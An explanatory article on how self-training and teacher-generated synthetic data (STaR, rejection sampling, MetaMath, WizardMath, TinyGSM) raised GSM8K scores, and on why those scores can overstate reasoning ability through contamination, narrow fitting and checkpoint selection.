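# Self-training and synthetic data methods that raised GSM8K scores

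## GSM8K and what a score on it measures

GSM8K is a set of 8,792 grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to test language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups greatly raised the GSM8K scores of small and mid-sized models by training them on material derived from GSM8K's own training problems. This material consisted of solutions the models had written themselves, or problems and solutions from a stronger model. This made the scores harder to interpret, because a model trained on many variants of these problems may have become better at reasoning about quantities or only better at GSM8K.

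### The problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), describes how GSM8K was built. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then organised the collection of the rest. Writers could start from draft questions generated by OpenAI's model GPT-3, or ignore them. The team told them not to reuse settings or templates, and computed similarity scores between problems to catch repetition. *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), gives the split as 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and ends in a single number. Each also comes with a solution that a person wrote in ordinary sentences, and models learn from the solutions in the training portion.

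In one published example, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn?

- Milk this morning: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons
- Milk in total: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons
- Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons
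- Revenue: 176 × $3.50 = $616

The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to see that "fewer than yesterday morning" refers to the 68 gallons, not the 82, and subtract the unsold milk from the total before multiplying by the price. A mistake at any step usually makes the final number wrong. The score depends only on that number, so a solution that reaches 616 by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

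OpenAI expected a bright middle-school pupil to be able to solve every problem, but according to its announcement, a small sample of 9 to 12 year olds scored 60% on a test drawn from the set. The company's best system at the time scored 55%.

Some GSM8K problems are faulty, so the highest meaningful score is somewhat below 100%. After a round of repairs, Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve a sample and found disagreement on 1.7% of it. *KisMATH* (2025) found a similar rate, with 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers among 1,000 test problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues were stricter and discarded 26 of 300 sampled questions as badly written, although their introduction puts the error rate at 5%. The estimates differ partly because the *KisMATH* check relied on disagreement between a single model and the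 answer key, while Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong.

Today's best models have roughly reached that ceiling. Vendrow and colleagues put frontier models at about 95% in early 2025 and noted that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K. By November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, listed 96.1% for a compressed model of only 27 billion parameters. The scores from 2022 to 2024 are therefore useful for studying training methods, but not for judging what models can do now.

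### Why 7,473 examples seemed too few

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from general text. The trainer gives the model a problem followed by its written solution and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that each successive word of the solution becomes slightly more probable. This is repeated for every example, usually several times. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 this way and found that the written steps made a large difference. A version with 6 billion parameters (6B) solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the final number.

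These were low scores for grade-school arithmetic. Extrapolating from the trend in model size, the team estimated that reaching 80% would take 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The trend in data was irregular, so that estimate was less certain, but they judged that the largest model would need at least 100 times more training examples, or about 750,000. Repeating the same examples was no substitute for new ones. Over 100 passes, the 6B model's single best guess kept improving slowly, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries fell sharply. The team attributed the drop to overconfidence from repeated training on the same data.

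Hiring people to write that many problems would have been very expensive. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scale AI paid annotators around $180,000 to produce GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in GSM8K's style. At that rate, roughly $150 a problem, 750,000 problems would cost more than $110 million. The estimate is crude, since the $180,000 also covered quality checks and some experiments, but it explains why researchers used models to write the problems.

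In self-training, a model attempts GSM8K's training problems, a script discards the attempts whose final number differs from the dataset's answer, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the rest. STaR works this way, and MetaMath combines the same kind of filter with reworded problems. The filter is easy to run because the dataset supplies the answers, but it also keeps solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning.

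Alternatively, a stronger model, the teacher, can write new problems and solutions to train a weaker one, usually by varying an existing problem, called the seed. WizardMath, TinyGSM and Orca-Math all use this method. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost of about $3,600 for 12.3 million such problems. Nobody has solved the new problems independently, so the teacher's mistakes can end up in the training data.

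### Why published scores do not line up

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of test problems that a model answers correctly with one attempt at each. Sources can still report different pass@1 scores for the same model. For Meta's Llama 2 with solutions in prose, the comparison table in *TinyGSM* lists 14.6% for the 7B version and 28.7% for the 13B version, while Zhang and colleagues measured 14.1% and 23.6%.

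Many published figures are based on more than one attempt per problem. In majority voting, the model generates several solutions with some randomness, and the most common final number becomes its answer. A verifier is a second model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. The system generates many candidates and submits the one the verifier rates highest. Both methods are legitimate because neither needs the answer key at test time, but they use much more computation, and a verifier adds the parameters of a second model. A related measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. It is best read as an upper limit on what a perfect verifier could achieve. The 1.3B model in *TinyGSM* reaches 94% on this measure with 32 attempts.

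A GSM8K score also depends on the form of the solution. A model that writes prose has to do its own arithmetic, whereas one that writes a short Python program can leave the calculation to the computer. However, Liu and colleagues note that code tends to do worse on questions that require solving an equation. The few-shot prompt, a handful of solved examples placed before the question to show the model what is expected, also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues used five examples from the GSM8K training set as their standard prompt. For comparison, they used eight simpler problems from elsewhere, with a different phrase introducing the answer. Finally, a script has to find the answer in the model's text. Zhang and colleagues' script took the last number and required an exact match, so "24.0" could be marked wrong if the answer key had 24.

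The table shows how far each of these choices can move the score of one model.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.1%, one attempt | 52.2%, majority of eight attempts | Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) after training on TinyGSM | 68.2%, one attempt | 81.5%, verifier's choice from 48 | Liu and colleagues |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) before that training | 32.4%, prose | 44.6%, Python | Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
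| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7%, five GSM8K examples | 76.0%, eight other examples | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2%, answer found by script | 95.5%, answer found by a person | Zhang and colleagues |

The Mistral row and the prose-against-Python row each draw on two papers, so other differences in set-up may contribute to those gaps. The most striking gap is the 57 points in the DeepSeekMath row. It probably arose because the model, under the standard prompt, phrased its answers in a way that the script could not match, rather than because the choice of examples changed its arithmetic that much.

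Scores also vary by chance. With 1,319 test problems and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is about 1.1 percentage points, so a two-point difference between two models is weak evidence by itself that one is better. The most reliable comparison is between the same model before and after a given kind of training, tested by the same team with the same prompt and script. Rankings that combine scores from different papers are much less reliable.

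### What a higher score can reflect

A large gain in a fair before-and-after comparison could have any of four causes, and these can occur together in one model.

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can happen directly, when a model learns from web pages that reproduce the test set, or indirectly, when a teacher model that has seen the test problems writes near-copies of them for its student. Liu and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words shared with the test set, ignoring numbers and punctuation, and found them in 22 of 11 million synthetic questions. They acknowledge that this kind of search misses paraphrased problems.

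Changing the numbers in a test problem gives a more direct sign of contamination, because a memorised answer is then wrong. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the rate of errors in logic, not calculation, on original GSM8K questions and on versions with slightly altered numbers. The error rate rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 points for Mistral 7B and only about 1 point for GPT-4o. For two other models it fell by 2 points. Contamination cannot explain a fall, so gaps of one or two points are probably noise, and only the larger ones give much reason for suspicion. Another test, used by Zhang and colleagues, measures the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of the test problems. A high probability suggests that the problems were in the training data, but their presence need not inflate the score. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their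 training data and did about as well on new problems as on the old ones.

Narrow fitting means that the gain depends on the style and problem types of one benchmark and shrinks outside it. This can happen even if no test problems leak. GSM8K problems are short stories with a few quantities, and the answer is almost always a positive whole number. A model fine-tuned on many imitations can become good at that form in particular. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the questions as "too clean to test for robustness", because an irrelevant detail can easily cause language models to make mistakes. A narrowly fitted model should keep most of its score when the numbers change or when the problems are new but in the same style, and score lower on problems that are structured differently.

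Selecting the best of many versions of a model can also inflate its score. Training produces many versions, and if a developer tests them all and publishes the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. Developers may be tempted to do this because GSM8K has no separate set of problems for choosing between versions, so a careful developer has to set aside some of the training problems. Zelikman and colleagues state in their protocol that they trained until performance levelled off and then "report the best results". If twenty versions all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best score would be expected to be about two points too high. Versions from one training run resemble each other, so the real figure would usually be lower. Selection can therefore decide a close contest between two methods but cannot account for a gain of twenty points. A developer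 can detect the effect by retesting all the versions on fresh problems and checking whether the winner's score falls back towards the others.

The developers hoped for transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of problems that the training data was not modeled on. Demonstrating transfer requires scores from before and after the training on a test that differs from GSM8K in more than its names and numbers and that was not used to choose the model.

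Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 70% on the GSM8K test problems, from 40% to 66% on new problems in the same style, and from 40% to 50% on problems of a different kind. Contamination and selection would then explain about 4 of the 30 points gained on GSM8K, narrow fitting about 16, and transfer the remaining 10. Subtracting the gains this way only works if the three sets are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange even for the first two.

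## Training on solutions checked against known answers: STaR, rejection sampling and MetaMath

Three methods from 2022 and 2023 keep only solutions whose final number matches GSM8K's known answer. STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning mostly use solutions written by the model being trained. MetaMath uses solutions written by a stronger model, which seems to explain much of its larger gain.

### The STaR loop

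STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, suits datasets that supply answers but few written solutions. One round goes as follows.

1. The trainer places a handful of solved examples before each training problem.
2. The model writes one solution per problem, choosing the most probable word at each point.
3. A script keeps the solutions that end in the known answer.
4. For each failed problem, the model tries again with the correct answer included as a hint. If the new solution reaches that answer, the script keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
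5. The trainer goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it on everything kept.
6. The newly tuned model attempts the training problems again, and the loop continues until scores stop rising.

Without step 4, problems the model never solves would never enter the training data. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, or fitting the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones. Several later variants continue from the previous round's model instead.

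The loop approximates a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise the average reward that its outputs earn. Here the reward is 1 for a correct final number and 0 for anything else. The total expected reward is then the model's chance of answering each training problem correctly, summed over the problems:

J = Σ<sub>i</sub> E[ 1(ŷ<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub>) ]

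In this formula y<sub>i</sub> is the known answer to problem x<sub>i</sub>, ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's answer, and E is the average over the solutions the model might write. To raise J, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the result is again an average over the model's own outputs:

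∇J = Σ<sub>i</sub> E[ 1(ŷ<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub>) · ∇ log p(r̂<sub>i</sub>, ŷ<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) ]

where r̂<sub>i</sub> is the written solution. If the answer is wrong, the first factor is 0 and the term disappears. If it is right, what remains is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning moves the model when it trains on that solution. Deleting the wrong solutions and fine-tuning on the rest therefore follows an estimate of this gradient. The estimate is rough, because STaR takes the single most probable solution instead of a random sample and then makes many updates on the same batch.

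Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. With solved examples in the prompt and no further training, the model solved 3.1% of GSM8K's test problems. Fine-tuning on the final answers alone raised this to 5.8%, while STaR reached 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. The 0.6-point difference is about eight test problems and could be due to chance, and the run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) switched the hints off for mathematical datasets in *AdaSTaR* because they clearly lowered scores.

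*Solving Math Word Problems via Cooperative Reasoning induced Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-J fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions scored 29.9%, nearly three times STaR's best. The results table does not include this comparison. The 29.9% is the best of three runs by a model with a calculator, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. STaR showed that a weak model can improve from a few worked examples and a list of answers, but it gave no reason to prefer self-written solutions where human ones exist.

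When Zhu and colleagues added self-written solutions to the human ones, GPT-J's score rose to 34.7% after one round and 34.9% after a second. They selected the self-written solutions using two verifiers as well as an answer check, so the gain does not come from the answer check alone.

### How wrong reasoning passes the check

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how a bad solution can pass an answer check. Rose bought 12 onions and 4 potatoes, four times as many of each as Sophia, so Sophia bought 3 onions and 1 potato, or 4 items. In one of the system's solutions, x is the number of onions Sophia bought. The solution starts with 4x + x = 12, goes from 5x = 12 to x = 4, and gives 4 as the answer. That answer is correct, but the equation is wrong, it is solved incorrectly, and the potatoes are left out. The system's own verifiers scored this solution 0.023, compared with 0.994 for a sound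 one.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, drew eight solutions per training problem from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A program then checked the solutions with correct answers by recomputing the arithmetic, comparing intermediate values and looking for impossible quantities such as a negative number of people. About 34% of them failed. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, which seems too strong. The model got 78% of its attempts right, so if a third of those were luck, flawed reasoning would have led to the right answer more often than to a wrong one. The program matches strings of text, so it can fail a sound solution for using a word like "total" for two different quantities. It also passes the arithmetic of any solution in which it finds no equations, so it can miss real errors.

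### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tune a model on the human solutions in GSM8K's training set, then have it write 100 solutions to every training problem. A script removes solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and keeps only one of any that use the same equations in the same order. The researchers add the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tune the original model on the combined set.

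The team tried this on Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 models. They also pooled the solutions from all five models and trained each model on the pool.

| Model | Human solutions only | With its own samples | With pooled samples | Distinct correct solutions per problem, own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 51.4% | 5.26 |
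| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 57.9% | 2.78 |

Training on a model's own samples added five or six points at 7B and 13B and nothing at 33B. The 33B model answered correctly in 89% of its attempts, but those attempts contained fewer than three different solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had largely memorised the human solutions and was repeating them. Variety also seems to matter more than volume in the smaller models, since keeping duplicate solutions gave similar scores. Pooling the models' samples gave about 14 distinct solutions per problem and helped every model. The 7B models were then also learning from larger ones, so for them this was not pure self-training.

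In the earlier work on STaR, by contrast, more varied sampling had hurt results. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7, but Zelikman and colleagues report that temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 consistently produced worse models than STaR without hints. They explain that more random sampling led to more right answers with bad reasoning, and in their addition experiments the written steps eventually became meaningless.

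The most likely explanation is how good each model was when it began sampling. Suppose that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time. A model that reasons soundly on 3% of problems, roughly GPT-J's starting level, would get nearly 2% more right by luck, so about 40% of the solutions it kept would be flawed. If a model reasoned soundly on half the problems, about 2% of its kept solutions would be flawed. Yuan and colleagues' models had already learned from human solutions and solved between 36% and 55% of the test set. Their script also caught miscalculations, and the human solutions stayed in the training data. Neither paper tested which of these differences mattered.

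### MetaMath

Rejection sampling adds solutions but no new problems. Yuan and colleagues also tried generating new questions and found little or no benefit. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had more success in *MetaMath*, where they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that scored 80.8% on GSM8K, to rewrite existing questions. They illustrate the method with a problem about James, who buys five 4-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound, for a total of $110. GPT-3.5-Turbo produces four kinds of training example from this problem.

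- **New solutions.** The question stays the same, and the model writes further solutions. A script keeps those that end in 110.
- **Rephrasing.** The model words the question differently, for instance by asking for the total James paid when he purchased the five packs. It then solves the new version, and the script again keeps the result only if the answer is 110.
- **Self-verification.** An x replaces the number of packs, and the question becomes a statement that James paid $110, followed by a request for x. The solver has to work backwards: 4 × 5.50 × x = 22x = 110, so x = 5.
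- **FOBAR**, a second backward form. The question keeps its wording apart from the x, and an added sentence gives 110 as its answer and asks for x. This avoids turning a complicated question into a statement.

The check also works for the backward questions, because the hidden number was in the original problem. For rephrased questions, it guards against changes in meaning. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 76.3% of the rephrased questions and 80.7% of the originals, which suggests that most rewordings didn't change the problem.

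The resulting dataset, MetaMathQA, has 395,000 examples. Of these, 240,000 come from GSM8K's training problems: 80,000 new solutions, 80,000 rephrasings and 40,000 of each backward form. The other 155,000 come from the training portion of MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems. Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the full dataset scored 66.5% on GSM8K at 7B, 72.3% at 13B and 82.3% at 70B. The two smaller models scored 22 to 25 points higher than models of the same size fine-tuned on the human solutions. The 70B model scored 1.5 points higher than its teacher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

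Yu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on GSM8K-derived and MATH-derived data separately, adding one kind of example at a time.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | From GSM8K: GSM8K score | From GSM8K: MATH score | From MATH: GSM8K score | From MATH: MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 41.6% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| New solutions | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.4% | 12.9% |
| Rephrasing | 59.7% | 4.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |
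| New solutions and rephrasing | 60.6% | 4.4% | 29.1% | 15.3% |
| All four kinds | 64.4% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 17.7% |

MetaMath's largest gain on GSM8K, 18 points, came from training on new solutions to unchanged questions. Yuan and colleagues had done almost the same with the same base model, but even their pool of roughly 100,000 distinct solutions raised its score by only about 10 points. The main difference is that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote MetaMath's solutions, while LLaMA models wrote those in the earlier pool. Training details may also have differed, but most of MetaMath's gain probably comes from using GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher rather than from rewriting the questions.

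An experiment with wrong answers supports this reading. Yu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 7,473 GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions with wrong final answers, matching the size of the human training set. It scored 43.6%, slightly above the 41.6% from training on the human solutions. The same number of correct GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions gave 52.2%. Checking answers therefore helps, but the model also learned something from GPT-3.5-Turbo's written steps when the final answer was wrong. One such solution is to a problem about how many 4-ounce hamburgers a contestant must eat to beat a record of 84 ounces. It correctly divides 84 by 4 but gives 21 as the answer, which would only tie the record.

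Backward questions appear to help more than the same number of new solutions or rephrasings. Starting from 80,000 new solutions, Yu and colleagues added 20,000 examples of one kind at a time. More new solutions raised the score by 0.1 points, rephrasings by 0.4, FOBAR questions by 2.3 and self-verification questions by 2.6. The team also measured the distance between the added and existing examples in a numerical representation of their text, and found a correlation of 0.972 between this distance and the gain. With only four kinds of data and differences of a point or two, that correlation is suggestive at best. Adding data did not always help, since mixing in a rejection sampling dataset of about 47,000 examples lowered MetaMath's score.

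Yu and colleagues built a test of 1,270 backward questions from GSM8K's test problems. Models trained on human solutions or rejection samples scored much lower on it than on the ordinary test, and MetaMath scored considerably higher than they did. The results show that earlier models had learned to solve these problems in one direction, but they are weak evidence that MetaMath can solve problems in unfamiliar forms, because the test uses the same two templates as its training data.

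MATH is a better test of transfer. Data derived from GSM8K raised the 7B model by 22.8 points on GSM8K, from 41.6% to 64.4%, but by only 2.7 points on MATH, from 3.0% to 5.7%. A smaller gain was likely because MATH is much harder, but the model could do better, since data derived from MATH brought it to 17.7%. The MATH-derived data also raised its GSM8K score from 13.8% to 34.6% without using any GSM8K problems. This asymmetry makes sense because competition problems also require multi-step arithmetic, while GSM8K problems involve little of the algebra and geometry in MATH. The GSM8K-derived data therefore mostly helped the model with GSM8K-like problems. Independent tests of related models have examined whether such gains extend to new problems in the same style.

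### What happens over many rounds

STaR was meant to produce better training data with each round. Later work finds that the improvement usually stops early, and that what happens afterwards depends largely on how solutions are checked. Zhang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five rounds on GSM8K's training problems, with each round continuing from the last, and compared several filters.

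| Filter | GSM8K at start | Best round | Round 5 | MATH-500 at start | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| Correct answer and step checks | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% |

MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH. Without a filter, the model ended up scoring lower than it started. Checking answers prevented that, but almost all of the gain was on GSM8K. The small decline after the best round of answer checking is within the one or two points by which Zhang's repeated evaluations differed. Checking the steps did better on both tests, so the rough program evidently selected for something useful, though perhaps not only sound reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time, because Zhang cut off answers at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces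 of words), which is short for a model that reasons at length, and drew the training solutions with a limit of 1,536.

STaR plateaus early partly because it trains more on easy problems than on hard ones. On a set of school science questions, Koh and colleagues found that ten rounds of STaR trained the model 10 to 13 times on easy questions and only once or twice on difficult ones. But correct answers to the difficult questions more often came with flawed reasoning, so favouring those questions added more of it to the training data. STaR also needs a suitable starting model. None of the variants they tried improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, so they had to switch to another model.

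Without known answers, repeated training is even less stable. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) finds that when models write their own questions, unsolvable ones become more common with each round. Keeping only answers the model gives consistently makes this worse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, trained a Llama 3 model on accumulated model-written problems and estimated its separate skills on GSM8K. Some strong skills, such as solving problems about money, improved, while weak ones such as algebra and scheduling got worse, a difference that an average score can hide.

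### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Developers now often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which pursues the same objective as STaR but also uses the failures. In the common algorithm GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt receives a weight. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the formula, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

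A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is an attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the wrong solutions less probable. STaR would give them weights of 1 and 0. If all eight are right, GRPO gives them all a weight of 0 and learns nothing from the problem, whereas an answer filter would keep all eight. GRPO thus avoids some of the overtraining on easy problems that Koh and colleagues observed.

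Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared rejection sampling with GRPO on artificial counting problems, using the same problems and answer check for both. The untrained model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 67.3%. It scored between 65.9% and 69.6% after one round of rejection sampling, depending on the choice of problems, and between 74.3% and 78.8% after GRPO. Three rounds of rejection sampling, each drawing on the latest model, closed about 30% of the gap on one set of problems. Chaudhry cites earlier studies in which rejection sampling came close to GRPO, but those drew new samples from the current model throughout training. The result is therefore evidence mainly against filtering one fixed batch of samples, as Yuan and colleagues did.

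GRPO made the model far more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but it did not increase the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

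## Training on problems that a teacher model wrote and answered: WizardMath, TinyGSM and Orca-Math

STaR and MetaMath filtered solutions by checking them against GSM8K's known answers. A problem that a teacher model has invented has no known answer, so these papers dealt with the teacher's mistakes in other ways. WizardMath used models to judge the problems and each step of the solutions. TinyGSM did not check whether solutions were correct and relied on having a very large number of them. Orca-Math mostly accepted the answers of a strong teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, as correct.

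### How much the teacher's errors matter

Wrong solutions in the training data seem to do little harm. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) compared fine-tuning on 39,000 successful generations with fine-tuning on 100,000 that included failed ones. The larger set lowered GSM8K scores by 0.6 points for Mistral 7B and 0.8 points for Llama 3 8B, which could be chance, and raised MATH scores by 1.7 and 3.0 points. Some of the MATH gain may come from having more examples. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), removing or correcting a GPT-4 model's wrong algebra answers made very little difference. *FLAMES* (2025) tested several filters on 150,000 generated problems and concluded that covering more problems matters more than having accurate solutions.

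Errors still do some harm. In the MetaMath experiment, training only on solutions with wrong answers lowered the score by 8.6 points. A minority of wrong solutions probably does little damage because most of their steps are sound and their scattered mistakes don't form a consistent wrong rule. The student is more likely to pick up a mistake that the teacher makes regularly.

Using a model as the judge is only a partial remedy for errors in synthetic questions and answers. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on finding such errors. Even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell well short of a full score, and models tuned for mathematics were often worse at checking than general models from the same family.

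### WizardMath

*WizardMath* (2023), from a team at Microsoft and the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, starts with the training problems of GSM8K and MATH and uses a model to rewrite each one over several rounds, which the team calls evolution. Upward evolution makes a problem harder by adding constraints or reasoning steps, and downward evolution makes it easier or produces an easier problem on another topic. The team prompts the model to list the parts of the problem it could change, plan changes to at least three of them, rewrite the problem and then review the result for inconsistencies.

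In one published example, Gary's rectangular pool needs one quart of chlorine per 120 cubic feet, and each quart costs $3. The evolved version has two cylindrical pools of different sizes, which need one quart per 100 cubic feet at $4 a quart. This is harder but less clear, because the answer is about $55 if Gary and his friend can buy fractions of a quart and $60 if each has to buy whole quarts. Another rewrite is unusable because it gives no numbers. The original says a snake is 10 feet long and its head is one-tenth of its length, while the evolved version calls the head "a certain fraction" of the total.

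Two reward models, which score text during reinforcement learning, are meant to limit such defects. The instruction reward model learns from rankings of problems and scores how well posed a problem is. The process reward model learns from another model's verdicts on individual steps and scores each step of a solution. The total reward is the problem's score multiplied by the lowest step score:

r = r<sub>problem</sub> × min(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>)

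Taking the minimum means that one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. One test problem asks for the number of cows and sheep at a farm and a zoo combined. A model worked out each group correctly but left the zoo's 20 sheep out of the total, so it answered 100 instead of 120. The process reward model scored the first six steps of this solution between 0.92 and 0.97 and the last three at 0.11, 0.10 and 0.06. Even with a perfect problem score, the reward would be only 0.06. A reward model trained on final outcomes gave the same solution 0.89.

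The instruction reward model has a weaker basis because GPT-4 ranked its training problems by clarity and difficulty together. In one published ranking, GPT-4 placed a question about a year's reading above a clear question about running sprints. The reading question has no single answer, because it says a year may have 13 months "due to a leap year" and gives ranges for most quantities.

WizardMath refers to two quite different sets of models. The 2023 paper reports a GSM8K score of 81.6% for the version based on Llama 2 70B, and a later revision reports 92.8%.

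| Llama 2 model | Before training | 2023 paper | Revision, fine-tuning only | Revision, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.6% | 54.9% | 77.4% | 84.1% |
| 13B | 28.7% | 63.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| 70B | 56.8% | 81.6% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

In 2023, the WizardMath team fine-tuned its models on 1,500 general conversations and new solutions to the roughly 15,000 original problems. Its own 70B model wrote the solutions, which were checked against the known answers. The evolved problems, which brought the total to 96,000, were used only in reinforcement learning, where ChatGPT judged the solution steps. For the revision, the team fine-tuned directly on 418,000 synthetic examples, and GPT-4 took over evolving the problems, ranking them and labeling the steps. Most of the improvement came from this fine-tuning, which alone put the 70B model 7.9 points above the finished 2023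 model. The original 7B and 13B models had scored 8 to 12 points below MetaMath's.

The revision also tests the components separately on Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on the human-written data gave 59.7%. Adding two rounds of downward evolution gave 74.5%, three upward rounds 78.6%, and all five rounds 81.2%. Any single round on its own added 10 to 14 points, so the first batch of GPT-4's material brought about half of the total gain or more. Each round changed the problems, the author of the solutions and the number of examples at once, so the test cannot separate the effect of evolution from that of a strong teacher. The teacher clearly mattered, since replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3 70B lowered the fine-tuned score from 82.8% to 76.7%.

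The effect of the reward models is easier to isolate because they were applied to models that had already been fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning with step scores alone raised Mistral 7B from 82.8% to 87.2%, and adding the problem score raised it to 90.7%. The same procedure raised MetaMath's Llama 2 7B model from 66.5% to 75.6%, so scores from imperfect judges can still be useful for training.

To guard against contamination, the team used an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. For each test problem, the team retrieved the five nearest training problems, had GPT-4 rate their similarity, and removed the closest matches, which cut the data from 448,000 to 418,000 examples. This method can catch paraphrases that a search for shared words would miss, but only if the embedding model retrieves them. Liu and colleagues considered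 this approach for TinyGSM and found that the embeddings they tried mostly reflected a problem's topic, not its structure.

When comparing fine-tuned models, the team saved twelve versions during each training run and reported the one that scored highest on GSM8K and MATH, the same benchmarks used for the comparison. The published scores may therefore also be a point or two too high.

The revised models also did well on seven other test sets, which range from school to college mathematics. The 7B model averaged 40.7% on these, compared with 21.9% for MetaMath and 4.6% for plain Llama 2. This is better evidence of transfer than a GSM8K score, but the training data also included problems evolved from MATH, so the problems derived from GSM8K may account for only part of the improvement.

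### TinyGSM

TinyGSM studied how small a model could be and still score above 80% on GSM8K. The main prompt gave the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, one GSM8K training question without its solution, and instructions to write ten similar problems in varied language, each at least four sentences long and followed by a complete Python program that computes the answer. In one of the resulting problems, Sarah buys 10 trays of food at $50 each and 8 cases of drinks at $20 each for a party. The program stores the four numbers, multiplies each quantity by its price and adds the products to get 660. For some of the data, the teacher wrote the questions first and the programs in a separate call. About a third of the problems come from GSM8K questions with irrelevant details added, to make the student model better at ignoring such details.

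The result was 12.3 million problems with programs. The filters removed questions that were very short or contained no numbers, and programs that did not run. Liu and colleagues state that they did not check whether the programs were correct, so a program that runs can still calculate the wrong thing. They considered keeping only the problems on which GPT-3.5-Turbo gave consistent answers, but those were mostly easy. An early student model solved over 87% of them, compared with about 50% of GSM8K's test problems.

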